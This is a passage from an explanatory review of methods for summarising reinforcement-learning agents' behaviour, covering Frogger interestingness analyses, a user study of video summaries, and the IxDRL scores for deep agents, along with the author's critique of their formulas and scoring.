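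Sequeira and Gervasio describe minima as highly undesirable situations for the agent to avoid. This fits Fear-water's lowest-valued state, in which cars surround the frog, but not room 0, where nothing can go wrong, or several of the minima they found for Optimized. These included the squares where a new frog appears after the last one dies or reaches a lilypad. A starting square has a low value mainly because the next reward is a long way off.

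Maxima are easier to interpret when the agent has learned the task. The Optimized agent's maxima were moments when the frog stood on a log with a lilypad straight ahead. The Fear-water agent's highest-valued state had the river ahead of the frog, a car behind it and the edge of the screen to its left. A person who knows the game can see that something is wrong with that, but the program treats it like any other maximum because the values are only the agent's own estimates.

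Some maxima may reflect a lack of experience. The researchers started every Q-value in Optimized and High-vision at 5,000, the reward for reaching a lilypad, to encourage exploration. An action the agent has never tried keeps this value. V is the highest Q-value in a state, so a state the agent has barely explored can look like one of its goals. Checking how often the agent visited each maximum and tried each action there would reveal such cases.

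The definitions also ignore how often one state follows another. A state that has led to lower-valued states 10,000 times stops being a maximum if it leads once to a higher-valued one. As long as the values stay the same, a longer record can remove states it already contains from the list of maxima and minima, but cannot add them.

### The likeliest way from a low to a high

The fourth analysis searches for the most likely path from a chosen state to a local maximum, using a network that links states by the moves observed between them. In the Frogger study, the paths began at local minima so that a clip would show the agent moving from a bad position to a good one. Paths could also start from a rare or uncertain state.

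The chance of following a whole path is the product of the chances of its steps. For each step, that means the chance that the agent takes the action, multiplied by the chance that the action leads to the next state:

p(path) = product over all steps of p(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a)

The manuscript prints a sum where there should be a product. Two steps with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 have a joint probability of 0.72, but their sum is 1.7, and adding more steps would make a path look more likely. The December 2019 version also leaves out the agent's choice of action, so the path could include actions that would probably work but that the agent rarely takes.

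The search uses a variant of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find the shortest route through a network. The algorithm adds up distances, so the usual method is to set each step's distance to the negative logarithm of its chance, which makes the shortest route the most likely one. For the two steps above, the distances are 0.105 and 0.223, which add up to 0.328, the negative logarithm of their combined chance of 0.72.

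When there are several maxima, the program finds the most likely path to each, multiplies the path's probability by the value of the maximum, and keeps the path with the highest result. For example, a path with a probability of 0.5 to a maximum worth 1,000 scores 500, so the program keeps it over a path with a probability of 0.1 to a maximum worth 4,000, which scores 400.

This rule fails if the values are negative, as they may be for an agent that has received mostly penalties. If two maxima are both worth −10, a path with a probability of 0.5 scores −5 and one with a probability of 0.1 scores −1. The program would pick the less likely path and present it as the agent's typical strategy.

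The network also joins steps from different episodes, so the most likely path may never have occurred in full. The risk is greater for an agent with a limited view. If the same state represents both a patch of road and a patch of grass, the program can join a step that arrives on the road to one that leaves from the grass.

Users can choose the start and end points themselves, for example to see what the agent would probably do next from a given position. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that this could also help answer "why not?" questions by showing where an alternative action would have led. The answers can draw only on recorded moves, so if there is no path from the riverbank to a lilypad, the agent may be unable to get there or may never have tried.

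### Further elements

The framework has three levels, which cover the task, the agent's interaction with it, and combinations of results from the first two. The appendix to the 2020 study lists more elements at each level. Some concern the task, such as actions whose results are hard to predict and states with unusually high or low rewards. Others describe how much of the environment the agent has seen, or which objects tend to appear together.

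Sequeira and Gervasio propose average *prediction error* as a test of how well an agent predicts the consequences of its actions. The error is the gap between a Q-value and the sum of the reward that follows and the discounted value of the next state. By that test Fear-water would be the best of the three agents, with an average error of 30, compared with 196 for High-vision and 270 for Optimized. The researchers explain that the other two agents, which played better, met extreme situations, where one choice could bring a very high or a very low reward. Fear-water avoids most of these situations because it never goes near the logs.

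Two elements identify contradictions. One is the "contradictory value", a state where the agent's Q-values rank the actions very differently than their immediate rewards do, perhaps because the agent passes up a small reward now for a larger one later. An observer might expect the agent to take the small reward, so these states are good places to offer an explanation before anyone asks.

A "contradictory goal" is a local maximum that isn't on a list of goals supplied by the designer. In Frogger, this meant any maximum without a lilypad straight ahead. Optimized and High-vision had none, but all three of Fear-water's maxima were contradictory. Of all the elements, this one shows Fear-water's problem most clearly. But it depends on the designer listing the right goals, and the researchers didn't include it in the clips they showed to people.

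### From elements to clips

The program builds a summary in much the same way as HIGHLIGHTS, with a budget that can limit either the number of clips or the length of the video:

1. It looks through the test episodes for states that belong to the chosen element, preferring the most extreme. For frequent situations, this means clips that pass through the most frequent state.
2. It cuts a clip with equal numbers of moves before and after the state. The Frogger clips had 10 on each side, making 21 moves or about five seconds. A clip of a sequence could last up to 80 moves.
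3. If it already has enough clips, it compares the new one with those it has and keeps the most varied set.
4. It joins the clips into one video, with a fade in and out around each.

The researchers added the fades because viewers sometimes couldn't tell which part of the behaviour a clip was meant to highlight.

The program measures variety using a distance between clips, which ranges from 0 to 1. It multiplies the largest distance in a set by the smallest and keeps the set with the highest product. For Frogger, the distance was the difference in game score, so that the clips would come from different stages of play.

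For example, if four clips have scores of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 on a rescaled range and there is room for three, the program drops the clip at 0.1. The largest distance between the remaining clips is then 1 and the smallest is 0.5, for a product of 0.5. The next-best choice, dropping the clip at 0, gives 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36.

Unlike HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, this rule doesn't require a new clip to have a higher importance score than the one most like it. But it works well only if the distance captures how situations differ. The frog may have the same game score when it is trapped by cars as when it falls into the river. The distance between those two situations is then 0, and so is the product for any set containing both. If an agent never scores, every set gets 0 and the rule has no basis for choosing, so weak agents are the most likely to get repetitive summaries.

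### When there is little to find

Sequeira and Gervasio state that the elements are not explanations. The analyses don't directly identify what is wrong with an agent or its training, and they don't provide a remedy. The 2019 manuscript called the clips "visual explanations", but the later version calls them "visual summaries". The later term is more accurate because a clip of a rare state shows only what the agent did there, and the viewer still has to work out why the state is rare and whether it matters.

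The analyses also reveal little about some agents. Sequeira and Gervasio point out that if all the state values are similarly high, highs and lows can't be told apart. If the values were exactly equal, every state would satisfy both definitions. If an agent's behaviour is highly predictable, it has no uncertain states. An empty list of uncertain situations isn't necessarily a sign of skill, as a user might assume, because an agent that always makes the same mistake would produce the same list.

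People set the thresholds by hand, which adds to the problem. Raising the limit for "certain" from 0.1 to 0.13 would include the state in which the frog took the same action 97 times out of 100. Anyone comparing two agents by how many certain or rare states they have should therefore repeat the comparison with other thresholds to see whether the ranking stays the same.

Visit counts, like the success counts, are of little use for an agent that works from camera images. *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says the original system works only with agents that learn in tables, and introduces new measures for deep networks.

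## Could viewers of such summaries tell what each agent could and could not do?

Sequeira and Gervasio tested their elements on people, using the three Frogger agents whose strengths and weaknesses they already knew. Participants watched clips of each agent and judged where it spent its time, where it struggled, how far it could get and whether it needed help. The researchers compared these answers with the agents' results in 2,000 test games.

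### The game and the three agents

A Frogger player has three lives. When two frogs have reached lilypads, the player moves up a level and the cars and logs speed up. The player loses a life if a car hits the frog, if the frog falls into the river or rides a log off the screen, or if a level takes more than 100 moves. The researchers also ended every game after 300 moves.

The Optimized agent sees cars up to 60 pixels away in its own lane and up to 40 pixels, or one hop, above and below it. The researchers adjusted these distances until the agent played very well.

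The High-vision frog sees cars up to 140 pixels away in its own lane and 120 pixels above and below. It perceives only a car's direction, not its distance. Seeing further therefore gives it more warnings about cars that pose no danger, and it crosses the road very cautiously.

Fear-water has the same vision as Optimized but gets the huge penalty for drowning. The researchers also started its Q-values at 0 instead of 5,000 to make it less likely to discover the lilypads by exploring, so the penalty may not be the only reason it never jumps.

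| Agent | Mean level | Lives lost in river | Lives lost to cars | Lives lost to move limit | Lives lost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 | 1.7 |
| High-vision | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 | 2.2 |
| Fear-water | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 | 3.0 |

### What people saw and answered

The researchers recruited 82 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid them $7.50 each. Participants read the rules of Frogger and took a five-question quiz. The researchers excluded five people who got two or fewer answers right or finished the whole study in under six minutes, which left 77.

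The study tested 11 kinds of summary. Six each showed four clips of a single element, such as local maxima or infrequent states. Three combined opposites, for example two clips of frequent states and two of infrequent ones. Another had six clips, one for each element, and the last showed a single sequence from a local minimum to a local maximum. Each participant saw six kinds, chosen at random, so 36 to 50 people judged each kind. Videos of the three agents appeared side by side in random order, with the score, level and remaining lives hidden.

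The researchers called the agents "players" and told participants that the players were different each time. They wanted people to believe they were watching humans and to judge each set of videos without relying on the previous ones.

For each player, participants selected the regions where it normally spent more time and those where it needed more practice. The options were the river, the grass beside it, the road and the grass at the bottom. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the player could reach advanced levels and that it needed help to improve. They also rated their confidence in their answers. They were asked to judge how each player would play in general, not just in the clips.

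### How the researchers scored the answers

The researchers paired each question with a result from the test games. They compared answers about time with the share of the game the agent spent in each region, and answers about practice with its deaths in each region. They compared ratings for advanced levels with the mean level reached, and ratings for needing help with the lives lost per game.

For the questions about regions, they converted both the answers and the results into shares that add up to 100%. They compared the two using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. For example, if an agent spends all its time on the road but participants select all four regions equally often (25% each), the divergence is about 0.55.

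They also used this measure to check whether the ratings reflected the differences between the three agents. To score the ratings of each agent separately, they used the *Hellinger distance*, which measures how far apart two bell curves are. Here, one curve represents people's ratings and the other represents the agent's results across games. The distance also runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap.

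### Which clips gave a fair picture

Lower figures in this table mean that people's answers were closer to the agents' results. The regions column averages six of the study's figures, covering time and practice for each of the three agents.

| Clips shown | Regions | Relative level | Relative need for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxima | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Minima | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Certain | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
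| Uncertain | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Frequent | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Maxima and minima | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Certain and uncertain | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Frequent and infrequent | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One clip of each element | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Sequence | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The main finding was that no kind of summary worked for every agent and every question. Clips of frequent situations had a divergence of 0.00 for the agents' relative levels but 0.73 for their relative need for help. Rating all three agents as equally in need of help would have given a divergence of at most about 0.46 by the usual formula, so viewers must have picked the wrong agent, probably High-vision, as the one needing the most help. High-vision's most frequent situations were on the road among cars, while some of Fear-water's were on the grass beyond it. A frog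 stuck in traffic may look as if it needs more help than one that has crossed the road, even if the second frog never gets any further.

Showing only good moments gave people a poor idea of High-vision's level. The Hellinger distance was 0.95 with maxima and 0.91 with certain situations, compared with 0.48 with minima and 0.52 with uncertain situations. People probably overrated High-vision when they saw only its successes. But clips of certain situations conveyed the differences between the agents very well, with divergences of 0.09 and 0.02. People may not need to see failures to pick the best of three agents, but they probably do to judge how far an agent can get.

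Showing only bad moments (minima) caused different mistakes. People underrated Optimized and saw little difference between the agents. Sequeira and Gervasio say that infrequent situations also led people to believe that all the agents fail equally, but the divergence of 0.92 for relative level is far too high for equal ratings. People probably thought High-vision was the best player. Its infrequent situations included standing on a log near the left edge of the screen, and a frog on a log has already crossed the road. Clips like these would make it look like a skilled player that spends most of its time on the river, when it spends most of its time on the road.

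Summaries that combined frequent and infrequent situations had the best average for regions and did well on both comparisons between agents. They were still poor at showing where Fear-water spends its time, with a divergence of 0.50, compared with 0.07 for summaries of frequent situations alone. Half of the clips in the combined summary showed situations that Fear-water was rarely in.

A single sequence also gave a fairly accurate picture of how the agents compared. Optimized's maxima were in front of a lilypad, whereas Fear-water's highest-valued state was beside the river, so the sequences could show that the two agents had different goals. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest using sequences when people have little time to watch, but a sequence could last up to 80 moves, nearly as long as four ordinary clips (84 moves).

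The summary with one clip of each element did poorly on both comparisons between agents. The researchers suspect that the variety confused viewers, and that seeing unusual or difficult moments in half of the clips led them to underrate the agents. But the summary did better than most of the others on the questions about regions.

People were least confident after seeing one clip of each element and most confident after seeing a sequence. This difference is weak evidence that the type of summary affected confidence, because the overall test gave a p-value of 0.047, above the study's threshold of 0.01, and the researchers picked the largest gap among 55 possible pairs. Confidence varied little between summaries even though accuracy varied a lot. As in the Pacman study, people didn't seem to know when the clips had misled them.

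### Problems with the scoring

Sequeira and Gervasio don't discuss the following problems, but they follow from the study's design and published figures.

The scores for "needs more practice" leave out lives lost to the move limit, which made up 3,027 of High-vision's 4,326 lost lives, or 70%. A viewer who noticed that the frog was too slow had no way to say so. If they selected the road, their answer would match the death counts, because cars caused most of the remaining deaths, but it wouldn't show whether they thought the frog was slow or bad at avoiding cars.

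The scoring also gets Fear-water's main weakness wrong. The researchers write that the agent's greatest difficulty is jumping onto logs in the river. But it never died there, so anyone who said it needed practice in the river moved the answers further from what the scoring treated as correct. The divergences for Fear-water on this question ranged from 0.44 to 0.80, and some of this apparent error may come from people giving the right answer. The lowest divergence, for the summary of frequent and infrequent situations, could even mean that fewer people noticed the problem.

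Death counts also depend on how often an agent faces a danger. Optimized drowned nearly six times as often as High-vision, but it reached far more lilypads. It drowned about once for every six or seven lilypads, compared with about once for every ten to fifteen for High-vision. Optimized faced faster logs at higher levels, so even these rates don't show that it is worse at crossing the river.

The Hellinger distance is no use for judging the ratings of Fear-water. If the average rating and the average result match exactly, the distance depends only on how spread out they are:

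H = √(1 − √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)))

Here σ₁ is the spread of people's ratings and σ₂ is the spread of the agent's results. Fear-water stayed on level 1 and lost three lives in every game, so σ₂ is 0 and H is 1 even if people's average rating is exactly right. The published distances are 0.98 or 0.99 for all 11 summaries on both questions, so they don't show whether people judged Fear-water correctly. The comparisons between agents avoid this problem because they use only averages.

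But those comparisons may exaggerate small differences. The researchers used exponentials to turn average ratings into shares. If the formula first multiplied the ratings by ten, for example, averages of 4.2 and 4.0 for two agents would become shares of 88% and 12%. The actual formula must have magnified differences considerably, because simple exponentials of ratings from 1 to 5 couldn't produce a divergence of 0.92. The figures may show little more than whether people identified the best agent on the question about levels and the worst one on the question about help.

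The study also had no comparison group that saw random clips, HIGHLIGHTS clips or a longer stretch of ordinary play. Random clips would mostly show frequent situations, so they might have done about as well as the clips chosen for frequency. The study can show that some elements were more informative than others, but not that any of them were more informative than random clips.

Each summary also seems to have used one fixed video per agent, so the result for frequent situations may depend on the four clips shown of each agent. Four other clips might have given viewers a different impression.

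### What the researchers recommend

Sequeira and Gervasio acknowledge that clips leave out much of what an agent does, and that people may fill the gaps with wrong assumptions. Participants may already have had an idea of how a normal person plays Frogger. Seeing three agents side by side may also have led them to judge each one against the best and worst in that set.

The researchers suggest showing performance figures alongside the clips. A note that Fear-water had reached no lilypads in 2,000 games would leave little doubt that it needed help. They also suggest explaining what the clips represent. If viewers had known that High-vision was in each of its infrequent situations no more than 150 times in 4,000 games, they might not have taken those situations as typical. The study didn't test either suggestion.

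### Later studies

There seems to be no direct replication of Sequeira and Gervasio's study. The closest later study is Amitai and Amir's comparison of DISAGREEMENTS and HIGHLIGHTS. Its first experiment used the same Frogger framework, but asked people which agent was better rather than where each one struggled. Separate HIGHLIGHTS clips worked poorly for those reasonably skilled agents, although in a preliminary experiment they had helped people compare agents with very different skills. Sequeira and Gervasio's agents reached average levels from 1.0 to 4.6, so their encouraging results may not apply to agents closer in ability.

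In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) call for tests of what people can do with an explanation, because ratings of confidence or understanding only measure opinions. The Frogger study did ask questions whose answers the researchers could check against results, but some of those results were poor measures of the right answer.

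Other studies have used tasks with clearer answers, which are easier to score. In *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023), participants watched pairs of robots heading for the same goal and picked the better one, then ranked three robots. In *From Actions to Words* (2025), which presents the SySLLM summaries, participants matched a summary to one of three agents shown in short videos. However, someone can pick the better robot without knowing where either one fails.

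*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets people request clips themselves, using menus to specify how a clip should start and end and what should change or stay the same in between. The program searches recorded traces for clips that match. In a test of the program, 13 graduate students had to work out what triggered a change in a simulated car's behavior. The car drove normally until it was in the second lane and directly above another car on the screen, and then it started trying to crash into other cars.

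Eight students used the query system and five watched a fixed set of 40 HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. Their final scores averaged 1.88 and 1.4 out of 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such small groups. The students had also made initial guesses after watching two example videos of the fault. Between those guesses and the final answer, the query group's average rose from 1.0 to 1.88, while the other group's fell from 2.0 to 1.4. The scoring may explain part of the fall, because students could initially get 2 points for including the right trigger among several guesses, but the final answer had to name one. Still, three of the five students with fixed clips rejected the correct trigger in favour of a more general one, and most of the group said it was hard to find clips that would test their ideas.

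With a system like this, someone watching Fear-water could ask for clips that start on the grass by the river and end on a log. The program would search the 2,000 test games and find none, which would be strong evidence that the agent never tries to cross. But viewers would have to suspect the problem before they thought to ask.

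## How is interestingness measured in agents built from deep neural networks?

An agent that plays the Atari game Breakout from the screen receives four frames of 84 by 84 pixels at every step, and a change in any of those 28,224 pixels makes a new state. The visit counts from the Frogger study would therefore mark nearly every state as both rare and certain.

Sequeira and Gervasio designed their IxDRL toolkit for agents built from deep neural networks. While the trained agent plays, IxDRL records what the agent's networks output at every step, such as the probability of each action and the value of the state. It turns these outputs into *interestingness dimensions*, scores meant to run from −1 to 1. It also scores states the agent has never met before. An earlier paper, *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, described five of the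 seven dimensions.

The available scores depend on how the agent learned. *Policy-gradient* methods train a network that gives each action a probability, while *value-based* methods train one that estimates V or the Q-values. Many agents have both kinds of network. *Distributional* methods estimate the probability of each possible total reward instead of a single average. *Model-based* methods train networks to predict the next state and reward.

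| Dimension | Meaning of a high score | Learning method that supplies the data |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The agent expects more reward than in most states | Value-based |
| Confidence | One action is much more likely than the others | Policy-gradient |
| Goal conduciveness | The state value is rising quickly | Value-based |
| Incongruity | The last step went better than expected | Value-based |
| Riskiness | The best action is far ahead of an alternative | Value-based or policy-gradient |
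| Stochasticity | The same action can have very different results | Distributional, or models that predict a range of outcomes |
| Familiarity | Several models agree on what will happen next | Model-based |

### The seven formulas

*Value* starts by rescaling V so that the lowest value in any of the agent's traces becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If v(s) is the rescaled value of state s, then:

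Value = 2 × v(s) − 1

*Confidence* uses the same evenness measure, E, as the Frogger study:

Confidence = 1 − 2 × E(s)

The program now calculates E from the policy's current probabilities instead of a count of past actions, so old exploration can no longer make a settled choice look uncertain. For continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a joint, the program measures how widely the policy spreads its choices.

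*Goal conduciveness* measures how fast the rescaled value is changing. The program estimates the change per step, v′, from the last few steps:

Goal conduciveness = sin(arctan(100 × v′))

The sine and arctangent only keep the result between −1 and 1. A rise of 1% of the agent's range per step scores 0.71 and a rise of 5% scores 0.98, so the score differs little between a fast rise and a very fast one.

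*Incongruity* is much like the prediction error in the Frogger study, but it uses state values and divides by the range of rewards in the task. If r is the reward for the last move, then:

Incongruity = [r + γ × V(new state) − V(old state)] / (highest reward − lowest reward)

*Riskiness* is meant to show how much a wrong action could cost. For an agent with Q-values, it is the gap between the highest and the lowest, as in HIGHLIGHTS. A policy-gradient agent has no Q-values, so the program uses its two highest action probabilities, p₁ and p₂:

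Riskiness = 2 × (p₁ − p₂) − 1

This formula gives the highest possible riskiness to an agent that always walks straight down an empty corridor. The printed formula can't reveal states where one action is especially undesirable, although Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that the score may do so. If three actions have a probability of 0.33 each and a disastrous fourth has 0.01, riskiness is −1, the lowest possible.

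*Stochasticity* starts from a measure of spread, D, for each action. D is 0 if the action always earns the same total, about 0.5 if all totals are equally likely, and 1 if only the best and worst totals occur, equally often. The score is the average over all actions of:

1 − 4 × |D − 0.5|

This peaks when D is 0.5 and falls to −1 at both ends of D's range. The formula as printed therefore gives an even chance of the best or worst result the same score as complete certainty.

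*Familiarity* needs several models that have learned to predict the next state from different samples of the agent's experience. With K models, and d standing for the distance between two of their predictions:

Familiarity = 1 − (2 / K²) × (sum of d over all pairs of models)

The models should disagree about situations the agent has rarely met, but they can also agree and all be wrong. The researchers used cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two lists of numbers, so predictions of (1, 1) and (5, 5) would count as identical.

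### Five steps of a trace

The robot in the six rooms illustrates how the scores behave. Suppose its moves sometimes go wrong, its values across all traces run from 0.6 to 1, its rewards run from −1 to 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. In one trace, it goes through the left door, fails to leave room 1 on its first attempt, reaches the last room before the table and then slips through the exit.

| Step | Place | Action probabilities | V | Value | Confidence | Incongruity |
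|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Room 0 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.72 | −0.4 | −0.72 | – |
| 2 | Room 1 | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 3 | Room 1 | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 | −0.04 |
| 4 | Room 3 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.005 |
| 5 | Exit | – | 0 | – | – | −0.95 |

At step 4, the rescaled value is (0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6), or 0.75, which gives a Value of 0.5. At step 5, the robot receives −1 instead of the predicted 0.9. The difference is −1.9, and dividing it by the reward range of 2 gives −0.95.

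Confidence is lowest in room 0, where the robot has two equally good routes and nothing can go badly wrong. Value and Confidence both peak just before the robot falls. Incongruity registers the accident only after it has happened.

Averaging Incongruity would hide the accident too. If the robot reaches the table from room 3 in 95% of attempts, the correct value for that room is 0.9. Each success there scores 0.05 and each failure −0.95, so 19 successes and one failure average 0. An agent that failed half the time would also average 0 if its value network had learned the correct value for that failure rate.

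### Hopper, Breakout and StarCraft II

Sequeira and Gervasio trained three agents, deliberately stopping short of the best possible performance, and recorded 1,000 traces of each.

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forwards by turning three joints. Its agent did very well, with an average total reward of 3,415 and a standard deviation of only 105. It was the only agent for which the program could compute all seven dimensions. The Breakout agent averaged 110 points with a standard deviation of 143, and often bounced the ball endlessly through empty space without hitting the last bricks.

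The StarCraft II agent commanded a small army that had to destroy an enemy command centre. It could capture buildings on the way to gain tanks or, better, aircraft that the command centre's defenders couldn't shoot down. It destroyed the command centre in 36% of traces, lost all its units in 25% and ran out of time in the other 39%.

The Hopper agent had the best results but very low Confidence, averaging −0.8. The StarCraft agent, which failed in nearly two-thirds of its traces, averaged about 0. According to the researchers, Hopper's Confidence was low because hopping is repetitive and the choice of action often matters little. Confidence in the foot joint rose to about 0.3 as the robot prepared to jump and was lowest in mid-air, where moving the foot has little effect.

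Hopper's training probably contributed as well, because its learning method, soft actor-critic, rewards a policy for keeping its actions random, as the method in the critical-states study did. The three averages also measure different things. Hopper's comes from the formula for continuous actions. The Breakout agent learned Q-values, which the researchers must have converted into probabilities by a method they don't explain.

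Confidence is more useful for comparing moments within one agent. The StarCraft agent was highly confident when it gave orders to aircraft and much less confident with tanks, and after winning tanks it often left its units wandering. Someone who knew only the 36% success rate would have no reason to examine how the agent used tanks.

### Grouping traces by their scores

An agent may behave differently under different conditions, and Sequeira and Gervasio tried to find these conditions by sorting traces into groups with similar scores. For Breakout, a trace ended whenever the agent lost a life. They averaged each dimension over each trace, measured the distance between every pair of traces, and ran a standard clustering program. The program's measure of fit was best with 14 groups, but they chose five because fewer groups were easier to describe.

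| What happened | Traces | Lives left | Average score | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the game, little progress | 451 | 3.5 | 12 | 248 |
| Early in the game, much progress | 226 | 3.7 | 318 | 2,879 |
| Ball bounces behind the wall of bricks | 70 | 1.0 | 359 | 740 |
| Late in the game, few bricks left | 190 | 0.3 | 29 | 332 |
| Ball lost low on the right-hand side | 63 | 2.0 | 37 | 166 |

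The groups differ clearly in scores and lives, although the program had access to neither. But all 70 traces in one group scored exactly 359 points in 740 steps, and all 63 in another scored 37 points in 166 steps. Each of these groups is almost certainly a single run repeated many times, so any reasonable measure would have put its traces together.

The groups also reflect outcomes more than conditions. In the first two groups, the agent had about the same number of lives left, but it scored 12 points in one and 318 in the other. Value rises when a run is going well, so averaging it over the whole trace helps to separate good runs from bad ones but does not identify why they differed.

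The StarCraft traces gave a more informative result. The program compared whole sequences of scores, stretching them in time so that similar events lined up. The best division had eight groups, but one contained a single trace, so the researchers analysed the next-best division, which had seven. Marines and Marauders are the two kinds of infantry an army could start with.

| What happened | Value | Confidence | Riskiness |
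|---|---|---|---|
| Marauders attack but fail or die | −0.48 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Marauders win tanks, then wander | −0.71 | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Marines attack an undefended command centre, or attack elsewhere and die | −0.39 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Marines win tanks, then die; tanks wander | −0.69 | −0.26 | −0.13 |
| Marines win aircraft, which destroy the command centre | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Same, but all the Marines die (3 traces) | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
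| Marines capture both side buildings, win tanks, then wander | −0.65 | −0.25 | −0.17 |

The type of infantry at the start divided the traces into two large branches, so the researchers could identify and test this condition. Confidence was low in all three groups with tanks, which suggests that the agent hadn't learned how to use them. But one group mixed attacks on an undefended target with attacks in which the army died. If the first is a capability and the second a limitation, the scores didn't separate them.

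The researchers write that Incongruity shows the agent clearly misjudging some situations, but the group averages they report range only from −0.01 to 0.01, which is weak support for that claim.

### Finding the features behind a score

SHAP divides a prediction among its inputs. Suppose a model predicts Confidence from whether the aircraft are attacking the command centre and whether the army is healthy. Given neither feature, it predicts the average, 0.4. It predicts 0.7 given only that the aircraft are attacking, 0.5 given only that the army is healthy, and 0.9 given both. Adding the information about the attack raises the prediction by 0.3 if it is added first and by 0.4 if it is added second, so the attack's share is the average of these, 0.35. The same calculation gives the army's health a share of 0.15. The two shares add up to 0.5, the difference between 0.9 and the average prediction.

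Sequeira and Gervasio described each moment of the StarCraft traces with 529 features, such as distances, the health of each force and the orders given. They then trained a model made of many small decision trees to predict each score, and applied SHAP to it. Value depended most on the distance to the command centre and other enemies, the health of both forces and whether the agent was attacking the centre.

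SHAP can also explain single moments. In one trace, Confidence in the aircraft dropped suddenly at about step 85. The SHAP shares and the replay both showed that the aircraft had turned away from the command centre while the ground units were fighting Marauders. The researchers concluded that the aircraft had been "forced" to help, and suggested retraining the agent so that ground units stay out of fights once it has aircraft.

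This is a reasonable guess, but SHAP explains the second model's predictions, not the agent's decisions. Some of the 529 features describe the agent's own orders, which may be results of low Confidence rather than causes. For example, an undecided agent may turn its aircraft around. Testing the guess would require setting up the same battle with and without the Marauders and comparing the policy's probabilities.

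The second model may also be less accurate than it appears. The researchers trained it on a random 80% of the steps and tested it on the rest, so most test steps had near-identical neighbours in the training data. Testing it on whole traces kept out of training would be fairer. Even with this advantage, the models for Goal Conduciveness and Incongruity predicted badly, probably because both scores depend on several steps, so the researchers left them out.

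### Do the scores measure competence?

Sequeira and Gervasio describe each score as a measure of competence along one dimension. However, they did no user study. They reported rewards and win rates alongside the scores, but did not test how well the scores predict success.

Rescaling makes Value unsuitable for comparing agents, just as it removed information about overall performance from the drone's Q-values. After rescaling, a weak agent whose values run from 0 to 5 covers the same range as a strong one whose values run from 0 to 100. Hopper's high average Value, above 0.5, shows only that most of the robot's states had values near the top of its own range, though the researchers took it as a sign of good performance.

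Value is also reliable only if the agent's estimates are right. Suppose a Breakout agent is stuck in an endless loop and will never score again, but its value network keeps predicting 10 more points, the most it ever predicts. Value is then 1, the maximum. Incongruity should expose the error, but with a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, it is only 0 + 0.99 × 10 − 10, or −0.1, at each step, so the 10-point error is barely visible.

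The value network may even give high values to something other than what the policy pursues. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents usually ignored it and ran to the end. The researchers found that the policy had learned to move right, while the value network had learned to give high values to a location. A rising Value would therefore be poor evidence that such an agent is getting closer to its intended goal, or even to the one its policy pursues.

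For policy-gradient agents, Riskiness adds almost no information beyond Confidence. Sequeira and Gervasio acknowledge that the two will usually be similar, and in the seven StarCraft groups the correlation between their averages is 0.998.

Competence also needs a standard from outside the agent. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) define competence as the skills and behaviour an evaluator expects if the agent is to perform a task to a desired standard. Their method compares the agent's likely outcomes with a target the evaluator sets, so the same robot can be competent to deliver a parcel by evening but not within the hour. None of the IxDRL scores includes such a target.

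### Comparing self-assessment with real success

A test has to compare an agent's self-assessment with what happened. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) sorts attempts into four kinds: confident successes, overconfident failures, underconfident successes and failures the agent expected. Hopper would be an underconfident success if judged by its average Confidence. The 1,000 StarCraft traces could support the full test, since each has a known result. The test could compare Confidence in the first 20 steps to see whether it was higher in the 36% of traces that the agent went on to win.

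Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, ran a similar test on CoinRun with the coin moved. Their agent handed control to an expert whenever its uncertainty passed a threshold. They tried five measures of uncertainty based on the agent's choice of action, including entropy, which Confidence also uses. The agent collected more coins with each of the five than with no help, but it did significantly better when it asked for help at random moments.

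The agent mostly asked for help at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level. Trinh and colleagues suspect that the agent's network doesn't represent the coin at all, since during training the agent could succeed just by running right. If so, its Confidence would stay high as it missed the coin, because it can't be uncertain about something it doesn't register. Checking for unfamiliar observations did better than the five measures but only about as well as asking at random.

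CoinRun might be an unusually hard case, but a larger comparison was also discouraging. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand over control, across 19 environments. None was consistently the best, and all fell well short of the best possible decisions.

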